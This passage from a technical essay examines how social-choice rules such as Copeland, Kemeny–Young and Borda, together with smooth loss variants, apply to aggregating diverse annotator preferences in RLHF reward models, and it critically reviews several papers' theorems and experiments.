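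The number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of responses. With m responses, the rule may need m tests for first place, m − 1 for second and so on, for a total of m(m + 1)/2. That is up to 28 programs for seven responses and about two million for 2,000. Nasipuri and colleagues propose an alternative that solves a single, larger program.

### Obstacles to using the rule

If annotators have linear preferences, the rule always has a ranking to return, because each annotator's own ranking is feasible and respects every unanimous preference. But if everyone prefers the medium-length response in the earlier example, no linear reward respects that preference, so the rule cannot fill first place and, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, returns nothing. They add that nobody can test the assumption of linear preferences without collecting complete rankings.

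Assuming a linear reward restricts little when annotators rank a few responses to one prompt. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with d features and at most d + 1 responses, a linear reward can produce any ranking if the feature vectors are in general position. A model with hundreds of features could therefore produce any ranking of four responses. The restriction matters because thousands of prompts share the same θ. Ge and colleagues place all the prompt–response pairs in a single election, so annotators would have to rank a recipe against a poem written for a different prompt, which RLHF does not normally require.

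Ge and colleagues note that the rule needs only the majority directions and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and that developers could estimate these by sampling. But a small sample can easily look unanimous when the population is not. If 90% of people prefer x to y, five random annotators will all prefer x 59% of the time, and the rule will treat that preference as binding. Enough of these false constraints could conflict and leave no feasible ranking.

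A developer could also get this information by estimating what kinds of annotators there are. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that in the linear model, two comparisons per annotator are enough in principle to identify the distribution of annotators' parameter vectors. The developer could then calculate the majority on any pair, but this too depends on preferences being linear.

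As with majority labels, the ranking alone doesn't determine the reward gaps that reinforcement learning depends on. The vectors (1, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 2, 1) both give the ranking that the rule chose in the seven-response example. With β = 1, ideal training multiplies the probability of e1 relative to a* by about 2 with the first vector and about 850 with the second.

The order also doesn't determine how to score new responses, which is the main purpose of a reward model. The vectors (1, 0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0.45, 0.44) rank the seven responses the same way, and both give a new response at (0.4, 0, 0) a reward of 0.40. The new response ranks above a* under the first vector, which gives a* 0.33, but below it under the second, which gives a* 0.47. All four guarantees hold for both vectors, so a developer would need another principle to choose between them.

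Ge and colleagues say their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. In a 2025 summary of the work, co-author Evi Micha wrote that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. The theorems are a good reason to test alternatives, but they don't show that a chatbot trained with this rule would be better.

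### Richer reward models and more even data

Most reward models are neural networks rather than linear functions. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the annotators linear but let the reward be a polynomial of any fixed degree, and found that both PO and PMC can still fail.

In the construction, two thirds of annotators care only about feature x and one third only about feature y. In most of the comparisons, the response with more x has less y, so the two groups disagree. The construction places the responses so that their best possible rewards equal −x − y, and it uses enough responses that no other polynomial of that degree fits as well. It then adds a near-copy of one response with slightly more of both features. Everyone prefers the copy to the original, but a reward close to −x − y scores the copy lower.

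This example needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses for polynomial rewards of degree k, which is 8 for quadratic rewards and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar PO failure for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units when the layer's width is fixed and the parameters are bounded. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size can fail too.

These results show that no fixed model size in these families guarantees PO on every dataset, but a large model may still satisfy it on a given one. A model flexible enough to give every response its own reward would rank by Borda count, which satisfies PO.

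Changing the data works better, at least in theory. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between its two feature vectors. If these differences have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions, ordinary loss-based training satisfies PO, even for pairs that never appear in the data (Theorem 4). The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and requires at least two annotators with different parameter directions.

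The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data, rotating θ towards an annotator's parameter vector without changing θ's length always lowers that annotator's loss. If θ gets a unanimous preference wrong, some rotation brings it closer to every annotator's vector at once. This lowers the total loss, so the original θ was not the best fit.

Both conditions matter, since Bradley–Terry can fail PO again when the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are unequal. The lengths are easy to equalize during training by dividing each difference vector by its length. Spreading the directions evenly may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones, which would be hard with hundreds of features.

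PMC can fail on perfectly even data too (Theorem 5), but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there. Suppose 51% of annotators have one parameter vector and 49% have another. PMC requires the output to follow the larger group exactly, so if 2% of annotators move from that group to the other, the output must switch to following the other group exactly. Leximax Copeland subject to PO switches in the same way when the two groups' rankings are feasible, whereas Bradley–Terry training on even data gives a direction between the two groups' vectors.

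## Kemeny–Young: the ranking with the fewest disagreements

Kemeny–Young combines Borda's separability with Copeland's respect for majorities. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that it is the only rule that does both, given a few further conditions. Phung and Hamel (2026) summarise the theorem in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*: only Kemeny–Young combines neutrality (treating all responses alike) and consistency (a form of separability) with the majority and Condorcet winner properties.

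Every response in a Kemeny–Young ranking beats or ties with the one directly below it in a majority vote. Suppose a ranking puts x directly above y although most annotators prefer y. Swapping the two removes more disagreements than it adds and affects no other pair, so the original ranking did not have the fewest disagreements. In the 23-annotator example, B, C, A meets this condition, but Borda's ranking, C, B, A, does not, because most annotators prefer B to C.

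### The most likely ranking, if there is a true one

Young's second argument, from 1988, treats votes as evidence about a single correct ranking. It uses a model that goes back to Condorcet, in which each annotator judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half, independently of all other judgments. If the correct ranking disagrees with D of the N pairwise votes, those votes have probability p^(N−D) (1−p)^D. This falls as D rises, so the Kemeny–Young ranking makes the votes most probable for any such p. In the 23-annotator example, B, C, A has two fewer disagreements than C, A, B, so with p = 0.6 it makes the votes (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as probable.

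The most likely ranking may not start with the response most likely to be best. If p is 0.52 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, C has a 38% chance of being best and B has a 36% chance. C's chance is higher because both rankings that put it first have few disagreements (32 and 33), while one of the two that put B first has 37. C is also the Borda winner, so a developer who cares mainly about the top response might prefer Borda when annotators do barely better than chance.

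Bradley–Terry fitting also finds the scores that make the votes most probable, but it assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap between two responses grows. That seems more realistic than a constant error rate, because people are less likely to confuse the best of nine summaries with the worst than with the second best.

Ge and colleagues reject the premise shared by both models because people who disagree over values are not making mistakes. The 1978 theorem does not assume a correct ranking, so it is the better argument for using Kemeny–Young in RLHF.

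### How hard the ranking is to find

Finding the Kemeny–Young ranking is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would prove that P = NP. This hardly matters for a single prompt. Four responses have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880, which a computer can check almost at once. Even 20 responses, with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, are manageable because an algorithm can build the best order from the best orders of smaller subsets, and there are only about a million subsets.

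Kemeny–Young therefore takes little computation in the jury version of RLHF, which merges rankings one prompt at a time. It also often gives the same order as Copeland there, because the two rules agree whenever the majorities contain no cycles or ties.

The computation becomes hard when one reward function must rank the responses to every prompt. If each response could have its own reward, a developer could solve each prompt separately. But when all the rewards depend on a shared parameter vector θ, a change that improves the ranking for one prompt can worsen it for another. Ge and colleagues note that m responses with d features have at most m^O(d) feasible rankings. With 2,000 responses and two features, there are at most about four million, which is few enough to check. But the exponent grows with the number of features, and reward models have hundreds or thousands.

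Approximation is possible when any ranking is allowed. According to Phung and Hamel, Copeland's ranking has at most four times the minimum number of disagreements if everyone ranks every response. For arbitrary vote shares, which may not match any set of complete rankings, the factor is nine. The Borda order, which sorts responses by the total vote share they lose, guarantees a factor of five. Minimising how many places each response moves between the annotators' rankings and the output guarantees a factor of two, the best known of the simple guarantees.

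These guarantees mean little when annotators are divided. In the 23-annotator example, even the worst ranking, A, C, B, has only 39 disagreements, 1.3 times the minimum.

### Linear Kemeny and the unanimous pair it reverses

Ge and colleagues adapt the rule to linear rewards by choosing the θ that minimises

Σ n(a ≻ b) · 1[θ · x_b > θ · x_a],

where n(a ≻ b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The rule has to exclude ties, since otherwise θ = 0 would reverse no votes at all.

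Bradley–Terry training minimises a sum of the same form, but with a smooth, convex penalty in place of the 0 or 1. A vote that the reward reverses by a gap of 0.1 adds 0.74 to the sum, and one that it reverses by a gap of 5 adds 5.01. Under linear Kemeny, each adds 1. The smooth penalty makes training practical, but it also made Bradley–Terry rank c above c′ in the six-response example. Linear Kemeny gets that example right, because a linear reward can produce the majority ranking and no other ranking reverses fewer votes.

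By the same reasoning, linear Kemeny always satisfies PMC. Like the classical rule, it is also separable. But it fails PO, as Ge and colleagues show with a counterexample that has 20 responses, seven features and six annotators.

The responses form seven groups: 1–2, 3–5, 6–8, 9–11, 12–14, 15–17 and 18–20. The feature values shrink tenfold from each group to the next, so all six annotators rank the groups in the same order and disagree only about the order within each group. Response 1 ranks above response 2 if θ₁ > θ₂. Responses 3 and 5 lie on the second and third features respectively, with response 4 halfway between them, so their order is 3, 4, 5 if θ₂ > θ₃ and 5, 4, 3 if θ₂ < θ₃. The pattern continues to the last group, whose order is 18, 19, 20 if θ₇ > θ₁.

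All six annotators prefer 1 to 2. In every other group, five annotators prefer the ascending order and a different annotator each time prefers the reverse. The ascending orders together require θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θ₇ > θ₁, which is impossible, so any linear reward must reverse at least one group.

Reversing responses 1 and 2 adds six disagreements. Reversing any other group flips three pairs, each of which then contradicts five annotators instead of one, adding 12 disagreements in total. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks 2 above 1, with 24 total disagreements compared with 30 for the next-best choice. It also fails majority consistency, since every annotator ranks response 1 first. Leximax Copeland subject to PO would keep 1 on top and reverse the last group.

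The failure depends on the six middle responses, one in each group of three. Without them, reversing any of the later groups would add only four disagreements, and linear Kemeny would respect the unanimous preference. Linear Kemeny counts a preference several times when it appears in several related pairs, which distorts the result much as clones distort the classical rule.

Ge and colleagues also add PO as a constraint, but find that the rule then loses separability. With 1 fixed above 2, the six annotators' own rankings tie at 30 disagreements each. Suppose the rule picks the first annotator's ranking. It also picks that ranking for a second group of three annotators, two of whom hold it. The third prefers 2 to 1, so when the groups merge, the preference for 1 is no longer unanimous and the constraint no longer applies. A ranking with 2 first now has 32 disagreements, against 34 for the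 ranking both groups chose, even though eight of the nine annotators put 1 first.

### Smooth versions of the count

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of reversed votes directly, because a small change in θ usually leaves the count unchanged. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace the count with a logistic curve to rank AI agents by their results. A vote for a over b adds σ((r(b) − r(a))/τ) to the loss. As τ shrinks, this term approaches 0 if the rewards rank a above b and 1 if they rank b above a.

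If c is a Condorcet winner, the terms for c and a rival b combine into c's winning margin times σ((r(b) − r(c))/τ), plus a constant. Raising r(c) therefore always lowers the loss. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that if rewards must stay within a fixed range, a Condorcet winner gets the highest allowed reward at the global minimum. Another response can share that reward if the range is narrow. In the earlier five-annotator profile, A is the Condorcet winner. With τ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 2, A and B both get 2. If the upper limit is 10, A gets 10 and B about 5.8.

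The loss is not convex, so gradient descent may miss the global minimum. Its gradient is also small for pairs whose rewards strongly contradict the vote. With τ = 1, if the rewards contradict a vote by a gap of 5, the gradient with respect to that gap has magnitude 0.007, compared with 0.993 under Bradley–Terry.

Gradient descent still worked well on small problems. Lanctot and colleagues compared its rankings with exact Kemeny–Young rankings on 865 real preference profiles with up to ten options. The two rankings disagreed on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the number of options. But when there were more than 500 options and a Condorcet winner existed, the method ranked that winner first only 56% of the time.

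They also ranked 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy and predicted the order of finish in 3,000 held-out games, each with seven players and so 21 pairs. At its best, the method got an average of 8.10 pairs wrong per game, against 8.34 for both Copeland and Elo, a rating system based on Bradley–Terry. A convex loss that does not guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner did slightly better, at 8.05. Both new methods' errors rose again with further training, so their best results on the test data make them look somewhat better than they are.

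An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose the same logistic loss for RLHF and call it Soft Kemeny. They prove that as τ approaches zero, any limit of the loss-minimising parameters gives a ranking with the fewest reversed votes among those the model can produce. The result requires a cap on rewards, because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. For a linear model the limit is linear Kemeny, which Ge and colleagues proved can fail PO, although the summary table in *Differential Voting* lists it as satisfying PO.

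### A Copeland loss that does not give Copeland

An and colleagues also propose a Soft Copeland loss. If Δ is the reward gap between two responses, and y is 1 when the annotator prefers the first and −1 otherwise, the loss is

−y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ².

The tanh term levels off as the gap grows, at a rate controlled by β, so that a large win counts little more than a narrow one. The second term keeps the gaps finite.

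They prove that for a single pair, the best gap favours the response that the majority prefers, which they note is also true of Bradley–Terry. They also prove that for any fixed rewards, a response's average tanh score approaches the share of opponents it outranks minus the share that outrank it. Because this holds however the developer chose the rewards, it does not show that minimising the loss produces Copeland's ranking.

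It does not, even when every pair receives the same number of votes. When β is very large, each vote that agrees with the ranking contributes −1 and each vote that disagrees contributes +1, so the best ranking has the fewest disagreements, as in Kemeny–Young. When λ is very large, the gaps are tiny and the tanh term is almost proportional to them. The best reward for each response is then proportional to its total margin over the others, which gives the Borda order. In the 23-annotator example, a very large β gives B, C, A, a very large λ gives C, B, A, and Copeland gives a three-way tie.

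An and colleagues tested their losses on simulated votes over five, seven or nine options, with a separate reward for each option. They report the results only in graphs and descriptions. Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny–Young ranking than Bradley–Terry did, and it always ranked a Condorcet winner first when the votes came from a mixture of hidden groups.

They also report that Bradley–Terry stayed far from the Kemeny–Young ranking in every setting, even when all the votes came from a single scale of utilities. This is surprising because Borda and Kemeny–Young give the same order if a larger advantage in utility means a larger vote share, and a fully trained Bradley–Terry model should find that order. Sampling noise or incomplete training is a more likely explanation than the loss itself.

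### Linear programming on real votes

Nasipuri and colleagues use linear programming instead, and test it on rankings by real people. They list the majority preferences and drop enough of them to break any cycles. They then solve for a θ that orders every remaining pair correctly by at least a small margin η. Where θ alone cannot do this, the program adds a correction, called slack, to individual rewards. It minimises the total slack plus λ times the total amount by which the reward gaps under θ alone fall below η. The developer keeps θ and discards the slack, which would not exist for new responses.

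With the slack included, the rewards always satisfy PO and PMC. θ alone does not guarantee PO, because no linear rule based only on majority directions can. Unlike linear Kemeny, the method gives a 3–2 majority the same weight as a 5–0 one.

The shortfall is only a proxy for the number of reversed pairs, since one large gap can outweigh several small ones. In an example from the paper, one annotator ranks four responses, each described by a single feature. From best to worst, the feature values are −1, −2, 60 and −3. A positive θ reverses two of the six pairs, and a negative θ reverses four. Nasipuri and colleagues report that with η = 1 and λ = 30 their program finds θ = 0.0158. But θ = −0.0161 needs less slack (3.03 against 4.95) and has a smaller shortfall (5.10 against 6.88). The program as they define it would therefore choose the negative value for every λ, reversing four pairs instead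 of two.

The real data come from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups discussing a political or social question. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of these elections and used a pretrained text model to turn each question and statement into 768 features. They also ran versions with fewer features. The table gives the share of pairs that each method reversed.

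| Features | All pairs, linear program | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, linear program | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

The 1.39% figure measures how well the method fits its own training data. The paper describes no held-out pairs, and 768 adjustable weights can fit many of the roughly 3,000 comparisons even if those comparisons reflect no general pattern. With 150 features, most of the advantage disappears, and Bradley–Terry reverses fewer of the unanimous pairs.

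The comparison also favours the linear program because it trains on majority preferences, which the test uses for scoring, while the Bradley–Terry model trains on individual votes. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels would have shown how much of the gain comes from the labels alone. Nasipuri and colleagues did not include that baseline, nor did they include leximax Copeland or linear Kemeny. Neither they nor An and colleagues trained a language model with the resulting rewards.
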